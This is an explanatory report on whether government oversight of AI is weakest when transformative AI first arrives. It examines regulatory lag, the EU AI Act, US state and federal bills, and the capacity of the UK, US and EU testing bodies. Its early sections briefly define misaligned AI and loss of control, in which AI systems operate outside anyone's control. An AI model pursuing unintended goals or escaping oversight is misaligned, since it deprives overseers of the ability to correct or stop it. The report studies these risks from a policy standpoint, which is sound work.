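# Whether Government Oversight Is Weakest When Transformative AI First Arrives

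## The claim and what it would mean for AI risk

Government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means testing AI models, supervising the companies that develop them and enforcing rules on those companies. Some people who think AI could cause a catastrophe expect governments to be least prepared when AI first transforms society, because laws and expertise take years to build, and better prepared some years later, once officials have had time to learn. If they are right, governments are more likely to miss a dangerous AI system early than late, which is a reason to hold back the most dangerous systems until governments are better prepared. If they are wrong, oversight would be no better after the wait, and might be worse.

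### Basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term this way in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to identify AI by its effects rather than its likeness to a human mind. An AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, yet still be poor at many things people do easily. The term is therefore broader than "artificial general intelligence", which means AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

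A comparison with the Industrial Revolution leaves much to judgement, so Karnofsky added three more concrete tests, any one of which would be enough. AI passes the first if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives a change of that size. It passes the second if, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, it could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its total wages as of 2016. It passes the third if a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, directly drives a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. Other writers use "transformative" more loosely, so *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposed separating several levels of transformation. The claim about oversight concerns the highest levels. A government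 that copes well with a technology as disruptive as the smartphone might still struggle with a second industrial revolution.

First arrival is the period, probably months or years long and with no clear start or end, in which AI first has effects on this scale. In explaining what it means by transformative AI, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy suggested that by 1810 the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution may already have been all but guaranteed, although most had yet to happen. A government that waits for clear evidence of change in wages or growth figures may therefore find that the decisions that fixed its course have already been made.

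Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that misalignment can arise because the mathematical objective used in training captures only part of what developers want. For example, a company may train a model to predict the next word when it wants a truthful and helpful product. In the worst case, called loss of control, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

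*AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka 2024) defines state capacity as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. For AI, it helps to divide this ability into learning what is happening, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. All three depend on staff, money, information and legal power. Pahlka thinks state capacity has declined across the advanced democracies and cites the botched response to Covid. A state can also have high capacity in general but very little for AI. For example, it might collect taxes efficiently but employ nobody who can judge a developer's safety tests.

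### Two propositions

The claim that governments will be weak at first and stronger later contains two propositions:

1. Government oversight of AI is at its lowest during first arrival.
2. Government oversight of AI improves afterwards.

People who say government oversight will be weakest when transformative AI first arrives tend to claim both that it will be weak then and that it will improve later. The usual argument supports only the first claim. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful but flexible powers, so a government that starts only once the risks are unmistakable will probably start too late. Bengio and colleagues similarly contrast the best AI systems, which improve noticeably from month to month, with major laws, which take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.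 None of this implies that governments will later catch up. The argument also doesn't apply to a government that starts early enough, and Winter and Bullock make it to persuade governments to start.

Government oversight could be weakest when transformative AI first arrives and stay that weak, because AI keeps changing as fast as officials learn. Oversight could also improve after first arrival without having been weakest then. It might have been even weaker in the years before and already be improving steadily when transformative AI arrives. Or it might improve for five years after first arrival, then fall below its level at arrival when public attention moves elsewhere.

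If government oversight will be weak when transformative AI arrives, that is a reason to prepare in advance. Only the claim that oversight will improve later gives a reason, once transformative AI is here, to hold back still more powerful models for a few years until government can handle them better.

### Absolute and relative readings

What both propositions mean depends on how oversight is measured. In absolute terms, oversight improves when an oversight body (a public body that tests, supervises or regulates AI developers) gains staff, skill, money or legal power. In relative terms, it improves only when the oversight gap shrinks. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight current AI requires and the oversight government can provide.

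Suppose an agency has 100 evaluators when transformative AI first arrives, but would need 200 to properly supervise the models then in use. Two years later, it has doubled its staff. Whether it is better able to supervise the models depends on how the number of evaluators it needs has changed.

| | Evaluators available | Evaluators required | Oversight gap | Share of the need met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
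| First arrival | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Two years later, need up by a quarter | 200 | 250 | 50 | 80% |
| Two years later, need up by three quarters | 200 | 350 | 150 | 57% |
| Two years later, need tripled | 200 | 600 | 400 | 33% |

In the bottom row, the agency has doubled its capacity while the gap has quadrupled. In the row above, the gap has grown from 100 to 150, yet the agency meets a larger share of the need than before. With these starting figures, the gap widens if the need grows by more than half, but the share met falls only if the need more than doubles. Anyone who says that oversight is "falling behind" should specify whether they mean the gap or the share. Headcount is also a crude unit, since one evaluator with good tools and access to a company's models may accomplish as much as ten without them.

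On the absolute reading, weak-at-arrival adds little to improves-later, because governments are expanding their powers. According to Bengio and colleagues, China, the European Union and the United States have all begun since January 2025 to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, disclosure rules, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Unless governments dismantle what they have built, oversight at first arrival will be stronger in absolute terms than it was in 2020, so "at its lowest" can only mean lower than in later years. On the relative reading, weak-at-arrival makes a distinct prediction that the oversight gap will be wider during first arrival than before or after it.

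The relative reading is the one that matters for the risk of catastrophe, because a model that its overseers cannot handle is no safer if there were even fewer overseers the year before. The absolute reading is still useful, since a government can decide what staff and legal powers to have. *The AI Adoption Gap*, by the research organisation Forethought, also reflects a concern for relative capacity. It urges the US government to adopt AI, partly so that democratic oversight keeps up with the technological power of other groups.

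Three groups reject improves-later, at least on the relative reading. People who fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, expect later oversight bodies to have more staff and power but to use them on the companies' behalf. Others expect AI to take over AI development, so that models improve faster than any oversight body can learn. A third group expects the first arrival to bring crises. In those crises, governments would turn to emergency powers, which let an executive act with fewer of the usual checks, and would damage the institutions that good oversight depends on.

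### What governments can contribute to safety

How much any of this bears on misaligned AI depends on how much of the work of safety falls to governments in the first place. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, offers a useful breakdown in the essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). Every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" help:

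- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. It extends the safety range.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given step in AI development involves. It shows how close the frontier is to the edge of the range.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. It stops the frontier from crossing the edge.

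Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

Governments contribute little to progress in AI safety, most of which happens inside the companies that have the models, researchers and computing power. A government can fund outside research and help protect the wider world against AI that escapes control, for example by improving cybersecurity, but the sums so far are small. Bengio and colleagues mention a grant programme for projects that protect societal systems, run by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. It offers up to £4 million in total. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

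Governments can do more about risk evaluation, but they start from a weak position. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests, and they often have in-house models that are more capable than anything on sale. Outsiders see only part of this. Governments, unlike universities and charities, can compel disclosure by law, but they still need people who can interpret what they receive. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of how prepared countries are, finds that they have made more progress in setting up institutions than in technical evaluation, verifying compliance, incident reporting or emergency response. A country can therefore have an oversight body well before that body is able to evaluate models or check that developers are complying.

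Governments matter most for capability restraint. A single company can hold back on its own, but if it leads the field, it can work on safety only for as long as its lead lasts, and if it drops out of the race, the others keep going. In a later essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith points out that solving such coordination problems is an ordinary function of a state. Carlsmith would have governments impose stricter requirements than AI companies face now. Companies would have to provide a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe, and could not proceed until a neutral third party had certified that they met clear standards.

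The tools are weaker between countries, which must rely on treaties, inspectorates and export controls because no world government exists to enforce a rule, and Carlsmith doubts that one would be desirable. But he thinks rivals may have less reason to race than people assume. Suppose the probability of extinction is 50% if one country alone builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field), 60% if its rival builds it first, and 10% if both go slowly. The first country has good reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival is waiting, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and waiting can easily be the better choice. Each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which leaves room for diplomacy, although a government that does not believe in the risk will race regardless.

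The different parts of oversight can therefore strengthen or weaken separately. An agency may become excellent at testing models and still have no authority to stop one. Political will, which Carlsmith regards as the main bottleneck for restraint, could rise sharply as AI begins to change people's lives. If the skill to evaluate models lags behind, a government would be willing to act but unsure where.

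### Why timing matters

Governments usually learn to regulate from accidents. Aviation authorities, for example, could study one crash and prevent the next. But there may be no second attempt after losing control of an AI system, so oversight needs to be good by the time the most dangerous models appear.

An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Divide the future into two periods, first arrival and later. Without government oversight, the more dangerous period carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the other a 2% risk. Suppose oversight averts a fifth of the risk during first arrival and three fifths later, consistent with the improves-later claim. The total risk over both periods is then about 8.7% if first arrival is the more dangerous period, and about 5.5% if the later period is. If oversight instead deteriorates, averting three fifths of the risk during first arrival and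 one fifth later, these totals are reversed, so postponing the danger raises the total risk from about 5.5% to about 8.7%.

The claim's implications for AI risk also depend on when the danger peaks. Some people expect the peak when transformative AI first arrives, while Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, puts it somewhat later, when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. The later the peak, the more depends on whether oversight improves after arrival, and the less on whether it is weak at arrival.

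Timing also affects what a pause can achieve. In the essay *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to greatly strengthen all three security factors but not yet able to disempower humanity. If the world can manage only a limited amount of restraint, this is the best time for it, because AI can do much of the safety work in the time gained. But Carlsmith is not sure that restraint is limited in this way, since early restraint might make later restraint easier by giving governments practice and working mechanisms. He is also suspicious of plans to develop AI as fast as possible and stop only at the last moment.

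Delay also means that people keep dying of causes that safe superintelligence might cure, and that civilisation stays exposed to its other risks. Carlsmith estimates the deaths at about 0.75% of living people a year and the other risks at about a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe a year. He concludes that waiting is worthwhile as long as each year lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. In the invented example, moving the danger from first arrival to the later period lowers the risk by 3.2 points, which would justify a wait of about four years by the 0.75% standard and about thirty by the 0.1% standard. Both figures assume that governments can start and stop the delay at will and that it has no side effects. Carlsmith expects real delays to have some serious side effects, including concentrating power over AI in few hands and losing ground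 to authoritarian states.

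## How long it takes to turn a new risk into an enforced rule

Regulatory lag is the time between when a risk appears and when governments enforce a rule that addresses it. The period when transformative AI first arrives may last only months or a few years. If regulatory lag is longer than that, the only rules binding AI developers during the period will be those that governments began writing before it.

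### Why law trails technology

The legal scholar Gary Marchant argued in 2011 that regulators face a "pacing problem", because new technologies arrive ever faster while legal and ethical oversight does not speed up. Larry Downes had stated a similar idea as a general law in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), that technology changes exponentially but social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The oversight gap may not keep growing after a technology first arrives, and governments may catch up, because few technologies improve exponentially for ever. Some law also applies to a new technology from the first day. People can sue over a dangerous product, and prosecutors can charge a fraud, even if legislators have never considered the technology involved.

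David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time they know, businesses, infrastructure and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this and recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can reverse cheaply.

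The Collingridge dilemma partly conflicts with the view that oversight is weak at first and stronger later. It implies that officials understand a technology better over time but lose power to change its course. In the first months of transformative AI, a government might understand the models poorly but still be able to restrict them without much disruption, because few people would depend on them. Five years later, it might understand them well but be unable to switch them off because hospitals could not operate without them.

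Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of Collingridge's dilemma the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks builds up slowly. Policymakers who act before they have enough evidence may lock in rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting may leave society exposed to a serious risk. Acting late is also more dangerous with AI than in Collingridge's cases, where a late regulator can still correct a mistake, though at great expense.

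### Where the time goes

Six things have to happen before a new risk meets an enforced rule, and each can cause delay:

1. Officials notice the risk. Companies usually know of it first, and the harm may take years to show.
2. Enough people agree that it needs a rule. Experts dispute the evidence, and those who would bear the cost object.
3. A legislature passes a law. Bills compete for time, and an election can send supporters back to the start.
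4. An agency or a standards body writes the detailed rules, which usually means consulting the public and analysing costs.
5. The government builds an enforcer by finding money, hiring staff and giving them legal authority.
6. The enforcer investigates and penalises violations, and companies challenge it in court.

The stages overlap, and a rule can return from a late stage to an early one. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) worked for more than eight years on a rule about injuries from repetitive strain and heavy lifting. It finished the rule in November 2000, and Congress then overturned it.

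Identifying a risk early does not guarantee a quick rule. In 2003 a plastic dust explosion killed six workers in North Carolina, and the federal board that investigates chemical accidents later recommended that OSHA regulate combustible dust. Two years after the recommendation, a sugar dust explosion killed 14 workers at a refinery in Georgia. Three years after that, iron dust killed five more people. OSHA still had no rule when the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) heard testimony about these deaths in 2012, nearly six years after the recommendation.

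The fourth stage is the easiest to measure. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed all 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 93 months (nearly eight years) from the first public sign of work to the final rule, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. On average, 39 of those months came after OSHA published its proposal.

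OSHA spent much of the time on analysis that courts and statutes require. It has to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in every industry it affects. Its staff gather the facts by visiting workplaces, but usually only where the employer agrees. Designing an industry survey instead and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year. The White House budget office then reviews the draft rule. Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* cites a witness who said this review takes from a few months to a few years.

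OSHA is slow compared with other agencies. *GAO Chief*, a report on the same hearing in the trade magazine EHS Today, says OSHA's average is 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and exceeds other agencies' averages by even more. An AI regulator would not have to study every industry in the country, so it might well be quicker. But GAO's averages leave out standards that OSHA had not finished when GAO reported, such as the one for silica dust, which OSHA had been working on since 1997. The averages also start when OSHA announced its work, which could be long after the hazard appeared.

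Deadlines seem to shorten the process. Congress or the courts set timetables for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the rest. But nine is a small sample, and Congress also waived some of the usual procedure for at least three of them, so a deadline alone might save less time.

Setting standards quickly carries risks. A court struck down the quickest standard, a 1989 update to the exposure limits for hazardous chemicals. The OSHA statute also allows emergency standards, which skip most of the procedure, but OSHA had not issued one since 1983 because it found the required evidence too hard to assemble. In an emergency, it relies instead on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, as it did in 2009 against a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death.

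### The dispute over whether US rulemaking has slowed

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied several decades of American federal rules and found that agencies went on issuing many rules, mostly fairly quickly. They found only weak evidence for the view, held by many lawyers, that rulemaking has "ossified". The legal scholar Thomas McGarity had argued in 1992 that court review, White House review and new analysis requirements had made rulemaking so laborious that agencies avoided it.

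The OSHA figures partly support both sides. The officials and experts GAO interviewed blamed delays on procedures added since 1980, but GAO saw no clear trend. The average time to finish a standard rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s. Over the same decades, the number of finished standards went from 24 to 23 to 10, as one would expect if McGarity is right that agencies respond to a heavier burden by attempting less. The two sides may also disagree partly because they are counting different kinds of rules. Most federal rules are minor and pass quickly, while a rule on frontier AI would be expensive for powerful companies and would attract the full set of objections.

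OSHA's record counts against the claim that oversight improves after transformative AI arrives. The agency opened in 1971, and it took 70% longer to set each standard in its third decade than in its second, despite having far more experience.

### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act is the longest-running attempt to take AI law through all six stages. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI by use, with bans on a few uses and strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

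| Date | Event | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on the main terms | 31 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines | 63 |
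| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for sexual abuse imagery apply | 67 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products apply | 87 |

The 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI, as Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later and had 100 million users within about two months. Legislators had to add rules for the models behind such products partway through the legislative process, and they were still arguing over those rules in the last weeks of negotiation.

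This is a standard example of the pacing problem, but it also shows an advantage of being slow. If the EU had passed the Act in 18 months, in October 2022, the law would have left out the most important kind of AI, and the EU would have needed a second law to cover it. Because the bill was still being negotiated, legislators could add the missing chapter.

The last two dates in the table are new. The original Act applied the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and those for AI inside products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both dates. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the first by 16 months and the second by 12. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

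Its preamble gives two reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and the bodies that would certify products. The delay therefore arose in the fourth and fifth stages, after the EU had passed the law and set the date it would apply.

The postponement did not change the dates for the duties that matter most for misaligned AI, which are those for general-purpose models, and the National Law Review warned companies against treating it as a general pause. Makers of the most powerful models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching these duties, and to require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Models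 already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm summary, the amendment also enlarged the enforcement role of the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The same amendment includes one of the fastest rules in AI law. Apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images had spread widely since the EU passed the Act, and legislators used the amendment to ban AI systems that produce such images without consent or that produce child sexual abuse material. The bans applied from 2 December 2026, barely a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. They moved quickly because the harm was plain, few people defended it, and a bill was already going through Parliament. A rule about misaligned AI would have at most the last of these advantages, unless an accident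 made the harm plain and hard to defend.

### US state laws

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier AI, and its binding rules come from the states. California went first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, just under 23 months after a state senator introduced SB 1047. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

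The Illinois legislature passed a third bill, SB 315. It was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three. The sponsors of a federal bill have since listed all three as state statutes.

The California, New York and Illinois laws are much alike. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a quantity that only well-funded companies can afford. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents. California allows 15 days for most reports, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Illinois also requires independent audits. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

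These laws help mainly with risk evaluation. State officials will learn of some dangers that companies would once have kept to themselves, and a company can be fined for ignoring its own published plan. But none of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so they add little to the government's ability to hold back development.

### Attempts to override the states

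AI companies and the Trump administration have argued that fifty different sets of state rules would slow American AI down. Congress could override conflicting state laws by passing a valid federal statute, but it has so far declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the other approaches the administration then tried. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single, light national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked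 for comments on a draft statement arguing that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

None of these is a statute. An executive order binds federal agencies but cannot repeal state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override the states here. At the end of November 2026, the courts had not settled the question.

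Pressure can weaken a law without a court ruling, however. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on AI that makes important decisions about people, and postponed it once before it took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one that relies mostly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado's legislators had already shown doubts by postponing the original law.

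| Measure | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Binding state law | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding state law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law once signed | Awaiting signature in June; since listed as a statute |
| Executive Order 14365 | Binds federal agencies only | In force; the power to displace state law is disputed |
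| FTC policy statement | A draft of the agency's own view of the law | Put out for comment in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | None until enacted | Before the House; sponsors revising the text |

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a draft they had published in June. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* sets out three tiers of duties, each adding to the one below:

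- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- Companies that also have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the past three years, would publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it.
- Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are good enough.

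The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days and a full one up to 90, renewable on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. No state has a comparable power, and it would let the federal government restrain AI capabilities directly.

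Congress has moved slowly. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to the public bill tracker LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, after a safety incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, a Democratic co-sponsor pressed for a September committee vote and for new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September the full House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer. Later that month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the November elections concerned electricity bills, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

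Members of both parties have noticed the risk and many agree that it needs a rule, so the delay here is in the third stage. That stage may also have to start again, because every bill that has not passed dies when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control the House, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI bill must still survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

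If the bill passed, its timetable would be tight. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to finish three sets of rules. These would set minimum requirements for safety plans, govern the licensing of verifiers, and define which changes to a model or plan are big enough to trigger new duties. All three would go through ordinary public notice and comment. Companies would have a year from enactment to publish their plans and arrange their first audits.

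Every OSHA standard in GAO's study took at least 15 months from start to finish. Two went from published proposal to final rule in under six months, so the 180-day deadline might be realistic for an agency that had its drafts ready on the first day, but the agency in this bill would have to appoint its head first. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the rules would be due at the end of December 2027 and the safety plans in July 2028. If the rules instead took the 55 months that OSHA averaged under a deadline, they would appear in February 2032.

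Some parts of the bill would not have to wait for the three rulemakings. The bill itself lists what a safety plan must contain, and the ordinary yearly audit does not require a licensed auditor. The Secretary could presumably also issue emergency orders sooner, since the rulemakings do not cover them. But the Under Secretary cannot license verifiers until the licensing rules exist, so the largest companies, whose models are the most dangerous, could go for some time without the strictest check in the bill.

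The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If this provision took effect immediately while companies had a year to publish their plans, some developers could have fewer duties in the first year of federal regulation than they have now. On 19 November Trahan proposed a later version that would avoid much of this problem by setting a federal "floor" that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast notes that someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stricter.

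### International declarations

International agreements on AI safety have mostly skipped the later stages. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they took on no legal duties. The declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025 was also non-binding, yet the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty, but it binds only countries that ratify it, leaves out national defence and lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies. None of these agreements provides an inspector or a penalty, though the declarations may speed up the second stage by making it harder for a government to deny the risk later.

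### Whether AI law is at its least developed now

In absolute terms, government oversight is not weakest when transformative AI first arrives. In 2020 no major jurisdiction had a law written for frontier AI, and as of December 2026 the EU and California both have one in force. It is unusual to have such laws before transformative AI has arrived. OSHA took more than 12 years to write its rule that employers must lock machinery off while workers clean or repair it, and people had been dying in such machines for generations. OSHA later credited the rule with a 55% fall in machinery deaths at ten steel companies between 1990 and 1997. For loss of control over AI, by contrast, a reporting duty already exists before the first disaster.

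A law written before a risk appears can still fail to cover it. The EU's original proposal made no provision for the technology that mattered most 19 months later. The state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations has a similar weakness, because better training methods could produce a dangerous model with less computing power. The oversight gap can therefore grow even in years when governments pass many laws.

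Governments also weaken and delay AI laws. Colorado weakened its law before it took effect, the EU postponed part of its own, and a federal statute could displace the state laws. Less AI law could therefore be in force when transformative AI first arrives than is in force today.

If transformative AI first arrives in 2027, developers will face the EU's rules for general-purpose models and the disclosure laws of a few American states, but probably no federal statute. A federal bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect around December 2028 if it moved as fast as California's effort, counting the time spent on the vetoed bill. It would take effect in April 2032 if it moved at the pace of the AI Act, which took 63 months to go from proposal to enforceable duties for general-purpose models.

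## The staff, money and access of today's oversight bodies

To oversee frontier AI, a public body needs technical experts, money and computing power for testing, access to unreleased models, and legal power over companies that refuse to cooperate. As of December 2026, no government is strong in all four. The American and British testing bodies depend on companies' consent. The European AI Office has legal power but a small technical staff, and China's regulators can stop a release but mostly look for forbidden content.

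### How one missing input wastes the others

Testing a frontier model is more like running an experiment than inspecting a factory. To find out whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, an evaluator has to design safe tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, measure how well novices and experts do on them, and then get the model to perform as well as it can. If the model fails, the evaluator has to judge whether it lacks the ability or the test was poor. Few people can do this work, and a government without them has to rely on the tests companies run on their own models.

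Testing also takes a lot of computing power, especially for AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own. If a test has 200 tasks and the agent tries each one ten times at $50 per attempt, testing one model would cost $100,000. Testing thirty models would cost $3 million, not including the testers' salaries.

What testers can find depends on which version of the model they get. The public version usually refuses dangerous requests, so testing it shows how good the safeguards are, not what the model could do for a thief who removed them. To learn that, testers need a version without safeguards, and preferably the developer's own test results. They also need access before release, because a company that learns of a danger later can patch or withdraw the model but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

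A shortage of staff, money, access or legal power can make the others nearly useless. A hundred good evaluators without early access will spend their time on products the public already has. Legal power and expertise each achieve little without the other. A bigger budget is therefore poor evidence of better oversight unless the body lacked money.

In a House of Commons exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. A minister pointed to other laws that cover chatbots once people are using them. The example is not quite fair to the institute, because it concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and may never have looked for this one. But its testers could not have ordered xAI to fix the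 problem even if they had found it.

### Three oversight bodies compared

All three Western bodies are young. The US Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. The European Commission opened its AI Office in 2024.

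| | CAISSI (US) | UK AI Security Institute | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | Small staff; no permanent director in November 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | More than 125 staff of all kinds in 2025; one of its five original units worked on AI safety |
| Money and computing power | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in 2024 | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year; another £120 million announced in October 2026 | About €46.5 million to set up; about €9 million for outside safety testing |
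| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with the major developers | Safety reports from companies that signed a voluntary code |
| Legal power to compel | None of its own | None of its own | Can demand information and access, and impose fines, since August 2026 |
| Trend, 2023 to 2026 | Grew until 2024; money then flat, leadership and publishing down in 2026 | Staff, money and access up; still relies on consent | From nothing to full enforcement powers |

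The British institute is arguably the strongest technically. DSIT (2026), the British science and technology department, reported in July that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, is used well beyond Britain. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a few organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

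This access depends on developers' goodwill. In February 2025 the government told Parliament that its testing was rooted in partnerships with frontier companies, and that the institute would test models from any country, open or closed (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute can download an open model and test it without permission, but by then everyone else can download it too. The developer of a closed model decides whether the institute gets access, in what form and for how long. In October 2026 the government announced plans to amend legislation and improve the response to AI security incidents (Muncaster, 2026).

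The European AI Office has the opposite problem. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from a developer, test a model through the developer's interface or examine the model's source code, appoint outside experts, and fine a developer that refuses. No American or British testing body has comparable powers. But the office also promotes AI research, industrial use and robotics, so its total headcount is a poor guide to how many of its staff can evaluate a frontier model. It advertised its first posts for technology specialists on the Commission's ordinary terms for contract staff, and in 2025 it sought outside contractors to build tests for several risks, including loss of control.

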